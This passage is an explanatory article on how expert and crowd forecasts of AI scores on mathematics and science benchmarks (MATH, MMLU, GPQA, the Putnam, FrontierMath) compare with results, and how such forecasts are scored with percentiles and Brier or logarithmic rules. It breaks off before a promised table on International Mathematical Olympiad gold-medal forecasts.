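# Evaluating expert forecasts of AI performance on university-level mathematics and science

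## What is being predicted: university-level competence and the tests that stand for it

Since about 2016, AI researchers, professional forecasters and university professors have tried to predict how soon AI would be able to do university-level mathematics and science. Experts are usually asked how well the best AI system will do, by a given date, on problems set for undergraduates. Many of those dates have passed, so we can now compare the predictions with the results, but only if we know what each expert was predicting. University-level competence can be measured only through marks on particular tests, and these tests differ in level, answer format and how strictly the answers are checked.

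Old scores can mislead because the systems have improved so fast. In September 2026, the model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 96.0% on a set of graduate science questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in the same month, and that the company's agents had solved at least 372 other long-standing problems by 6 October.

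### Four readings of "university level"

University-level competence is the ability to solve the problems that universities set undergraduates in mathematics, physics, chemistry and related subjects. A forecast about it may be about a benchmark score, an exam grade, a rank among human competitors, or reliable ability across a whole syllabus. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

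Most of the numerical forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a marking rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks appeal to forecasters because their scores give a question a clear answer. One example is *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* on Manifold, a site where anyone can bet play money on future events. Its resolution rule (the conditions, fixed in advance, that decide what counts as the outcome) uses the highest accuracy anyone has reported by 31 December 2026, from any AI system that works under realistic constraints and has no unfair advantage over the people who take the test for comparison. The question is therefore about the state of the art, meaning the best score any system has reached by that date, across many attempts by many laboratories. The system an ordinary student uses in a browser may do much worse.

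Professors and journalists more often think in grades. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that OpenAI's top model scored 700 out of 800 in 2023 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and that teenagers who weren't fond of algebra did better. Because students take the SAT before university, that score doesn't measure university-level competence. Any grade also assumes that a candidate who can answer the questions on the test can answer most of the others that could have been set. Examiners can choose ten questions out of a possible thousand because people generally learn in a way that makes this true, but it need not be true of an AI system.

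Rank differs from mastery in another way, because it depends on how hard everyone else found the paper. The clearest case is the William Lowell Putnam Competition, an annual contest that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs for undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico. In December 2025, 4,335 students took it, and MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) reports a top score of 110 out of 120 and a median of 2. According to Rutgers' *General information about the Putnam Exam*, 20 points, or two complete solutions out of twelve, is typically enough for the top fifth. A system that solved only two problems could therefore outrank four-fifths of a field of keen mathematics students.

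A layperson probably takes "university level" to mean something stronger, that the system will correctly answer any problem from the course. No single score measures this. As of October 2025, the best single run that the research organisation Epoch AI had seen on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, scored 29%. But 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). A forecaster who had predicted "about 30%" and one who had predicted "more than half" could both have claimed to be right about what AI could do that month.

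### The tests

Forecasters have relied heavily on MATH, although it is a high-school test and so only a proxy for university-level competence. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes its 12,500 problems, which come from American school competitions and cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. In one problem, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to count the different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7, because one pair is all yellow and six pairs have two different colours. A program grades only the final answer, which the system puts in a marked box, and not the working. It compares the answer with the key after applying some rules that treat 0.5 and 1/2, for example, as the same number.

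The human baseline for MATH comes from only six university students. Hendrycks and colleagues gave them 20 of the problems and an hour to solve them without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18, missing two only because of small arithmetic errors. A system that scores 90% therefore matches the medallist's score under those conditions, which is impressive but does not show whether it could pass a first course in real analysis.

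MMLU is broader and shallower. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes its 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for graduate admission and medical licensing. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%, and marking consists of matching a letter. In one college mathematics question, the test-taker must decide whether the complex numbers z for which z² equals |z|² form a pair of points, a circle, a half-line or a line. The answer is a line, because z² can equal a non-negative real number only if z is real. The paper estimates expert-level accuracy at 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of human test-takers where exam boards publish one and an educated guess elsewhere.

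MMLU also contains the college-level science tests that have been available to forecasters, including College Chemistry. Some of the physics questions are fairly easy. One says that a dropped ball accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared and asks for its acceleration just after it is thrown downwards instead, with no air resistance. The answer is still 9.8, because only gravity acts on the ball. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on College Chemistry. With a hundred or so questions in a subject, guessing would score within about four points of 25% most of the time, so the chemistry result is no evidence that GPT-3 knew any chemistry. Forecasting questions usually concern the average over all 57 subjects, which can be high even if a model does very badly in one of them.

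The standard test for science above the undergraduate level is GPQA, particularly its hardest part, GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions that Epoch AI describes as PhD-level multiple choice in chemistry, physics and biology. According to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page kept by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, people with PhDs in the relevant field get 65% of the questions right, while skilled people from other fields get only 34% even when they can search the web. This gap is intended, since the test is designed so that looking things up helps little. Because experts average only 65%, a system that scores 70% is already above "expert level" despite missing almost a third of the questions.

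The Putnam is the only one of these tests that universities use for their own students. It lasts six hours over two sessions, each with six problems worth ten points apiece. The problems require only undergraduate mathematics, but Virginia Tech warns entrants that they are often tricky. Nearly all the credit is for proofs. Problem A1 of the 2025 paper, for example, begins with two different positive integers, m and n. The fraction (2m + 1)/(2n + 1) is reduced to lowest terms, its numerator and denominator become the new m and n, and the process repeats. Candidates must prove that after some point 2m + 1 and 2n + 1 never share a factor greater than 1.

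The proof uses the difference between m and n. Each step doubles this difference and then divides it by d, the greatest common factor of 2m + 1 and 2n + 1. Both of those numbers are odd, so d is odd. The odd part of the difference, which is what remains after removing all factors of 2, therefore shrinks when d is greater than 1 and otherwise stays the same. Because it is a positive integer, it can shrink only finitely many times, so d equals 1 from some step onwards, as claimed. Starting from 1 and 4, for instance, the fraction 3/9 reduces to 1/3, the odd part of the difference falls from 3 to 1, and no common factor appears again. Bhargava, Kedlaya and Ng (2025) give this argument in one paragraph in *Solutions to the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, and the official solution in MAA's *Putnam 2025 Solutions* (2026) uses the same idea.

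FrontierMath begins at the level of difficulty where the Putnam ends. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The system submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression, and gets one point or none. It may also write and run programs while working on a problem, which Putnam contestants cannot do. Such choices are part of what researchers call elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing time and number of attempts they use to get a system to perform.

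FrontierMath contained many faulty problems for most of its existence. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and dropped 12 more, together 42% of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The current version has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4. Anyone who forecast a FrontierMath score in 2025 was therefore partly forecasting how a system would do on a faulty test. The Manifold question allows for this by switching to any updated version of comparable difficulty, which is sensible, but it means that the test changed after people had placed their bets.

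### What a mark establishes

A final-answer check, as in MATH or FrontierMath, tests whether the output agrees with the key. It is objective and takes little effort, and a correct answer is good evidence of ability when it is hard to guess, but the check does not directly test the reasoning. In Problem A2 of the same Putnam paper, for example, the task is to find the largest a and the smallest b such that sin x lies between a·x(π − x) and b·x(π − x) for every x from 0 to π. The answer that Bhargava and colleagues give is a = 1/π and b = 4/π². A candidate with a calculator could divide sin x by x(π − x), see about 0.318 near the ends of the interval and 0.405 in the middle, and recognise both numbers. A final-answer check would give this candidate the same mark as one who proved that the ratio never goes outside those values.

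A human mark on a proof shows that a competent reader followed the argument and either found no gap or found one and decided how many marks to deduct. This is the closest method to what a university examiner does, but it is slow, and markers differ. AI companies can also hire their own markers, so a forecast about a proof competition needs to specify whose marks count.

A proof that a computer can check needs no human marker. The AI system writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as stated is true, barring a bug in Lean itself. However, the stated theorem may not match the original problem, because someone has to translate the problem into Lean and may do so incorrectly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a newer benchmark of 68 unsolved problems that accepts only Lean proofs. For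 18 of them no translation existed, so Epoch AI had an AI system write one for each and is still looking for experts to review the results. Writing proofs in Lean also adds work that has little to do with mathematical insight. Problem A1, whose proof above is one paragraph, took an automatic prover 652 lines in Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. An 18-page proof about distances between points in the plane grew to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A low score on a Lean benchmark may therefore reflect difficulty with writing proofs in Lean as much as difficulty with the mathematics.

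None of these methods tests understanding. Mathematicians accept OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof as correct, yet James Maynard of Oxford told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. University teachers set proofs partly to see whether students understand, and a correct but unreadable proof would serve that purpose poorly.

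### Contamination and saturation

A score can overstate ability through contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a system's training data. MATH and MMLU are exposed to it because their questions came from public sources. Solutions to Putnam problems circulate freely within hours of the exam. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve FrontierMath problems private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The evidence so far does not suggest that this access has inflated OpenAI's scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems held out from OpenAI and 25% of the others. Leakage would produce the opposite pattern, although the difference was not statistically significant. The same model solved one problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's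 author, that cut out much of the intended work. This is not contamination in the strict sense, and a human researcher would be praised for it, but the problem was easier than its author thought.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond is saturated, since the top three entries in Artificial Analysis' ranking lie between 95.3% and 96.3%, a spread of about two questions. So is FrontierMath Tier 4, where a system has solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Yet a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on the 68 Erdős problems, with one attempt and a budget of $300 for each. A forecast of 95% on a test with a maximum of 100% can be at most five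 points too low, however much the systems improve, so late forecasts on an ageing benchmark can look accurate without much insight.

### Who makes the forecasts

AI researchers know the methods and often see results early. Some of their forecasts are formal, and others are asides in papers. For example, the article that introduced MATH contains a pessimistic projection of how large a model would have to be to do well on it. Subject experts, such as mathematicians and physics professors, know what makes a problem hard for people, but even excellent knowledge of this kind may not help them predict what AI can do. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. He was judging the problem and how close people were to solving it, and he gave no date for a machine to do so.

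Superforecasters are generalists who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. They tend to be careful with probabilities and to have little inside knowledge of AI. Open crowds forecast on sites such as Metaculus and Manifold, where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it as news comes in. The site combines these forecasts into one distribution. Participants select themselves, so a crowd may include many AI researchers or hardly any.

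Unlike outsiders, company leaders know what their unreleased models can do, but they also have products to sell and investors to impress. Their predictions are hard to score because they usually come in interviews, without a probability or a resolution rule. Insiders do not always overestimate progress, however. Five years ago, OpenAI's researchers were elated when a model scored 55% on a test of school arithmetic, compared with 60% for children aged nine to twelve. Mint reports that progress since then has been far faster than even the researchers expected.

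## What the predictions are based on

Forecasters who agree on the test, the deadline and the resolution rule can still give very different numbers because they reason from different evidence. Some extrapolate past trends, while others list the improvements that researchers are likely to make, judge how hard the problems look, try current systems, or rely on what people inside the laboratories know. Each method depends on an assumption about AI progress that has failed at least once in the past five years.

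### Continuing a trend

Trend extrapolation means predicting a future value by assuming that the past rate of change will continue. The forecaster doesn't need to know why systems improve. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, which the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt wrote in July 2022, gives the best MATH scores as 6.9% in March 2021 and 50.3% at the end of June 2022. A straight line through those two points reaches about 83% in June 2023, when the best score was 69.6%. The line assumes a steady rise, but nearly all of the earlier gain had come at once, from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on technical writing.

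A trend can also speed up. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) rated the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks on one scale. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A line fitted to the data up to September 2024 was slightly too low for the following year, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues chose that date because reasoning models were just about to appear, so this small error is close to a worst case.

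They also looked for when the trend changed. The best fit was spring 2024, with progress of 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 after. This is weak evidence on its own, because the same procedure found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. The fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed a steady trend. A forecaster who used the average pace across all of AI would therefore probably have underestimated progress in mathematics.

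In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, which looks prudent. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too low.

### Points or logits

Todd also admits to the mistake of not fully appreciating that, under steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%. He had thought of it as more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

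The usual way to make such comparisons is with logits. The logit of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100%. For 2% it is ln(2/98), or −3.89, and for 4% it is ln(4/96), or −3.18, so the rise is 0.71. Going from 10% to 20% is a rise of 0.81, but from 10% to 12% is a rise of only 0.20. The scale is symmetrical around 50%, so the step from 80% to 90% is also 0.81.

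Ho and colleagues' model gives a reason to expect steady progress in logits. In their formula, the logit of a score equals α(C − D), where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is large when the problems are all about equally hard. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2 and capability grows by 0.55 a year, the logit rises by 1.1 a year. A score of 10% then becomes 25% after one year, 50% after two, 75% after three and 90% after four. Someone who extended the first year's 15-point gain in a straight line would predict 70% after four years.

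The choice of starting point can matter even more than the scale. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the best score on FrontierMath in late 2024 was 2% until OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported about 24%. At the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%. The table continues the trend from each starting point for another year, for both FrontierMath and MATH.

| Test and target date | Earlier scores | Line in points | Line in logits | Result |
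|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 6.9%, then 50.3% | 83% | 88% | 69.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 2%, then 40.7% | 79% | 96% | 94% by September |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 24%, then 40.7% | 57% | 60% | 94% by September |

On MATH, the logit line did worse than the straight one because it extrapolated even larger gains from Minerva's jump. On FrontierMath, it did very well when started from the 2% score and badly when started from the 24% score, although the two scores were only weeks apart. The good result was also partly luck, since the 2% came from a preliminary evaluation with a single trial. The logit scale corrects for the shape of the curve, but it doesn't predict how fast progress will be over the next year.

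Faulty questions put the real maximum score below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, a perfect system scores about 90%. A system that rises from 80% to 88% has then mastered almost everything, but extending the trend on a logit scale predicts 93% and then 96%, which no system could reach by answering correctly. Guessing also distorts the scale by raising the real minimum. It earns 25% on MMLU, which looks better on the logit scale than 10% earned by solving problems on FrontierMath. Forecasters can correct for both by measuring from the real minimum and maximum, but the share of faulty questions is often unknown until someone checks them.

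New tools can also break the trend. Soon after Steinhardt's June 2023 deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run programs. This is a rise of 0.85 logits from 69.6%, about as much as going from 10% to 20%. People disagreed over whether such a score should count, since many mathematics contests ban calculators. A trend line that mixes scores with and without tools would make the difference look like a gain in reasoning.

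### Learning from earlier benchmarks

A new benchmark has no past scores to extrapolate from, so forecasters often look at how quickly scores rose on earlier ones. They have to assume that the new test is about as difficult as the old ones and that laboratories will put similar effort into it. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) applies this idea broadly, using the same kind of curve for machine-learning records and for speedrunning, in which players compete to finish video games as fast as possible. Its forecasts beat a simple baseline. It also describes sudden large improvements as unlikely but possible, and Minerva's jump the year before shows why that possibility matters.

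This reasoning led some people to overestimate AI progress in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast the best scores that AI would reach by the end of 2025. One test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Some respondents argued that benchmark scores approach the maximum quickly once they start rising steeply, and others argued that laboratories were working hard on this test in particular. The median forecast was 88%, but the best score actually reached was 80.9%.

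Epoch AI, which analysed the survey, considers these arguments broadly right and is slightly puzzled that they failed. It estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, and models had between them solved 87% of the problems at least once. An S-shaped curve may describe most benchmarks well without showing how long models will take to solve the last fifth of the problems.

### Adding up the improvements

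Steinhardt tried to work out where the gains on MATH would come from. In July 2022 he spent an hour with his research group, some of whom had helped create the benchmark, listing ways to improve on Minerva by 30 June 2023. The method assumes that the list includes everything important, that the separate gains can be added together, and that somebody will make the improvements.

Steinhardt estimated some of the gains from Minerva's own results. Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer, which raised its score by almost 17 points. When the medium-sized version made 256 attempts at each problem, it produced at least one solution with the right answer and correct reasoning for 68% of the problems, 25 points more than it scored by majority vote. A better way to choose among the attempts could therefore add as many as 25 points, and Steinhardt could easily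 imagine a gain of 8.

Another item came from PaLM, the model on which Google had built Minerva. PaLM had been trained on too little text for its size, and training it on enough would help about as much as making it four times bigger. Because a model 8.7 times bigger had scored 7 points higher, Steinhardt guessed that this change would add about 4 points. His estimate follows if each doubling in size adds the same number of points, since a fourfold increase is two doublings and an 8.7-fold increase is a little over three.

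When he checked the list a year later, a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics held the record. The table compares his estimates with his later breakdown of the gain.

| Source of gain on MATH | Estimate in July 2022 | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among many attempts | 8 points, at most 25 | About 10, but ineligible |
| More training on technical text | About 5 | −1, since GPT-4 had less of it |
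| A base model with enough text for its size | About 4 | 4 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A larger model | About 2 | 5 |
| More training data as models grow | Not on the list | 2 |

The middle estimates in the table add up to about 23 points. Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 14 points and took 21 as his median, if a large organisation tried. He later put the gain at 18 points, although the published scores differ by 19.3. The breakdown is partly guesswork because OpenAI had released few details about GPT-4.

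The total was close largely because the errors cancelled out. The item with the most potential, a better way to choose among attempts, added nothing to the official result because the researchers who found one used training data that the resolution rule excluded. The larger model helped more than twice as much as he had guessed, and he forgot that larger models usually train on more data as well. He also overlooked that a new model could be worse than Minerva in some way, as this one was in its training on technical text. The close total is therefore weaker evidence for this kind of reasoning than it looks.

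Besides the list, he considered Minerva's remaining mistakes. About 30% were calculation errors, which looked fairly easy to fix and were worth about 15 points. He also extended the past trend at 60% of its pace, because progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after the first big gains, and got 71%. He then counted six leading language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year with none is 18%. For large projects devoted to mathematics, he assumed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. Both kinds of work could stop at the same time, and a new model might not be tested on MATH at all, so he put the chance of no significant progress at 12%. Combining all this gave him a median of 71%, which he raised to 73% because the Metaculus crowd forecast was 74%.

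For MMLU, Steinhardt relied more on past rates of progress. DeepMind's model Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva did better in the 19 science and mathematics subjects, scoring 75.0% against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model that combined their strengths would gain 20.1 points in a third of the 57 subjects, or 6.7 points overall, for a score of 74.2%. Steinhardt thought there was about a 65% chance that someone would build one. He expected about 3 more points from further progress in science and mathematics, and gave a 20% chance of major advances in letting models look up facts. These and other improvements brought his forecast to about 79%.

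Steinhardt then added 10.8 points for a year of progress at three-quarters of the past rate. He added them to 74.2%, a score no model had yet reached, which gave 85%. Adding them to the actual record would have given 78%. Past progress already included gains from combining good ideas, so he counted some of the improvement twice. This did not make his forecast too high, because his final median of 82% was still below the result of 86.4%. GPT-4 achieved that result mainly through its size and training, without looking anything up or writing out its reasoning. Steinhardt had correctly expected general improvements to matter most, but he probably underestimated how much they would help.

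### Judging by human difficulty

Many experts judge how hard a problem is for AI by how hard it is for people. This works only if roughly the same problems are hard for both, and on FrontierMath experts have both overestimated and underestimated the difficulty for AI. When the benchmark was new, the mathematician Terence Tao called its problems extremely challenging. He thought that in the near term, basically the only way to solve them without a real expert in the area was for someone like a graduate student in a related field to work with AI and algebra software. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 24%.

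An Epoch AI researcher then made the opposite mistake. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. A score near 75% seemed reasonable if AI could soon solve most of the graduate problems. In May 2025 the researcher expected the best score to pass 50% clearly by the end of the year, but it reached 40.7%. The levels didn't separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't, partly because a system can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument.

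Todd's reasoning about unsolved problems relied on another distinction drawn from human ability. He thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea, and partly for this reason he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027. The Navier–Stokes proof came 15 months before that date. The gap is real for people, since many who do well in exams never prove a new theorem, but it was a poor guide to how soon AI would solve such a problem.

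### Trying the systems

Forecasters who use AI every day often judge from their own trials. Trying a system is a good way to find weaknesses, but a few attempts with an ordinary product may be a poor guide to the best result that any laboratory will get by the deadline. For example, a person who asked the medium-sized Minerva each MATH problem once would have seen about 28% correct answers. A majority vote over many attempts gave about 43%, and at least 68% of the problems had a correct solution among 256 attempts. The last figure was a better hint of where research could go next than the first.

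Repeated trials give a better idea of what existing models can do. In an October 2025 article listed in its *AI in math*, Epoch AI used them to estimate that the models of the day could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. By September 2026 the record was 94%, according to Todd. The estimate concerned only the models available at the time, and would have been far too low as a forecast for the next year.

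### Inside knowledge and outdated baselines

Employees and early testers sometimes already know the result they are asked to forecast. One participant in two forecasting contests declined to answer the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did. Inside knowledge is less useful for events that depend on future work, because it helps only if projects finish on time. Todd finds that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. When they said something would happen in six months, it was better to expect it in six to 18 months. Even so, they did better than most outsiders who accused them of hype.

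Forecasters outside the AI laboratories also have to guess which results the laboratories will publish. This mattered for Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks in the AI Digest survey. Many respondents thought laboratories would be reluctant to report high scores, since these might suggest that a model was dangerous and bring more scrutiny. Others, who didn't extrapolate from earlier results, said the tasks looked hard. The median forecast was 62%, and the actual result was 82%. Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, so their explanations may not represent the whole group.

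The respondents also started from an outdated score. The survey listed the best Cybench result as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Binksmith and colleagues were unaware of this result while the survey was open. The difference is 0.42 logits, and adding it to the median forecast would raise the forecast from 62% to about 71%. The old baseline could therefore explain at most roughly half of the error.

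Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, where some people started from 55% and others from the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3. Binksmith and colleagues later said that the o3 score didn't count because it allowed five attempts at each problem. The o3 announcement also affected the FrontierMath forecasts, which went from much too low to somewhat too high.

A more recent baseline would not always have made the forecasts much more accurate. The survey also asked about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's August revenue. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the newer figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue reached $30.4 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

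Other rationales show how little some respondents had looked into the tests. A few predicted an average score above 1.82 on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, although 1.82 is the average of the estimated maximum scores for those tasks. Pessimists about OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate a computer, argued that models were bad at interpreting images, but it turned out that systems could do many of the tasks through text commands instead. A revision in July 2025 also changed most of the OSWorld tasks, so the problems systems faced were partly different from the ones forecasters had considered.

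### Predicting from computing power and other scores

Researchers have tried to replace such judgements with measured relationships, most often between a model's score and the computing power used to train it. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that a simple formula can predict benchmark accuracy directly from training computation. Such predictions are less reliable for models trained with far more computing power than those used to fit the formula. In one set of tests, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts from smaller models were useful when those models had at least about a hundredth of the target model's computing power. When the forecasts relied only on models below that level, the errors grew and the fitted formula became unreliable.

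Mathematics scores are particularly hard to predict from training computation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of models with public weights to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of training computation. They fitted an S-shaped curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, more than the intended 2% of newer models scored above the curve.

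Zhang and colleagues estimate that, over the whole period, the attainable score on those MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% for models with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Better training methods produced a gain in mathematics that a forecaster looking at size alone would have expected only from much bigger models. The pessimistic projection in the article that introduced MATH also relied on size alone. The good results on the other benchmarks came from a fairly easy test, since most of the periods lasted only three months and the comparison left out models with more computing power than any in the earlier period.

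Another approach is to predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model explain more than 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models share, so a model that does well on a few tests usually does well on many others. Their method converts percentages to logits, fills in the missing scores and converts them back to percentages.

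The researchers predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from models released earlier and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the calculation counts each known score as a prediction with no error. An error of about five points is still respectable, because a different testing set-up alone can change a score by more than that. The predictions were more accurate when the data included recent models and closely related benchmarks, and less accurate on benchmarks where scores varied widely.

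This method can estimate how an existing model would do on a test where its score hasn't been reported, but it can't predict when a better model will arrive. It is least reliable on new and very difficult benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that most models score near zero on these, which makes the tests look harder than they are. A forecaster who trusts this estimate of difficulty will expect progress to come too late. The method could help most with outdated baselines. The organisers of the AI Digest survey didn't know o1's Cybench score, but they might have realised from its published results on other tests that 35% was too low.

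## How a forecast is scored against a result

The simplest check is to compare the point forecast with the result. Steinhardt's median of 73% for MATH in June 2023 was 3.4 points too high, and his median for MMLU was 4.4 points too low. Errors like these are easy to compare, but they don't show how surprised the forecaster should have been, which depends on the probabilities he gave to the other possible scores.

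### Medians, percentiles and intervals

A result's percentile shows where it fell in the forecaster's distribution. It equals 100 × F(y), where y is the result and F(y) is the probability the forecaster gave to a score of y or less. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither should have surprised him much.

Coverage is the share of results that fall inside a forecaster's credible intervals. Over many questions, about 90% of results should fall inside the 90% intervals. If far fewer do, the forecaster was overconfident, and if all of them do over a long series, the intervals were probably too wide.

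A forecast can be reasonable even when its median is far off. Suppose the best score on some test turns out to be 68%, and two people had predicted it with bell-shaped distributions. Anna's median was 57%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so her 90% interval ran from about 41% to 73%. Ben's median was 62%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, so his ran from 60.4% to 63.6%. Ben's median was closer, but he had given almost no chance to a score as high as 68%, while Anna's interval included it.

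Real forecasters have also been overconfident. In 2021 Steinhardt's research group paid professionals on the forecasting site Hypermind to predict scores on four benchmarks. Their median forecast for MMLU in June 2022 was 57%, and the result was 68%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) points out that their credible interval could easily have included a result this far from the median, but it did not. The result on MATH also fell outside its interval. If all four 90% intervals had been well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%.

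The site limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may partly explain why results fell outside the forecast intervals. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his MMLU interval would have contained the result without this limit. He thought this was very unlikely for his MATH interval.

### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into one number, usually a penalty, so lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the stated probability of "yes", and let y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The Brier score is (p − y)². It is 0 for someone who was certain and right, 1 for someone who was certain and wrong, and 0.25 for anyone who said 50%. The logarithmic score is −ln p if the answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) if it is no. It is also 0 for someone who was certain and right, but it has no upper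 limit. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is q but states p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only (p − q)² depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between the forecast and the result, forecasters could lower their expected penalty by exaggerating. Someone who believed the chance was 8.6% would expect a penalty of 0.157 for stating 8.6% and 0.086 for stating 0%.

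Prizes can bring back the incentive to exaggerate. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest on a single event in which only the best score wins. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50%, and knows that rivals are entering 10% and 90%, can't win with an honest answer, because one of the rivals will be closer whether or not the event happens.

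Forecasts of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad show how much the choice of scoring rule can matter. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to a gold by 2025 and domain experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The table gives the penalties for that outcome and for no gold by 2025.

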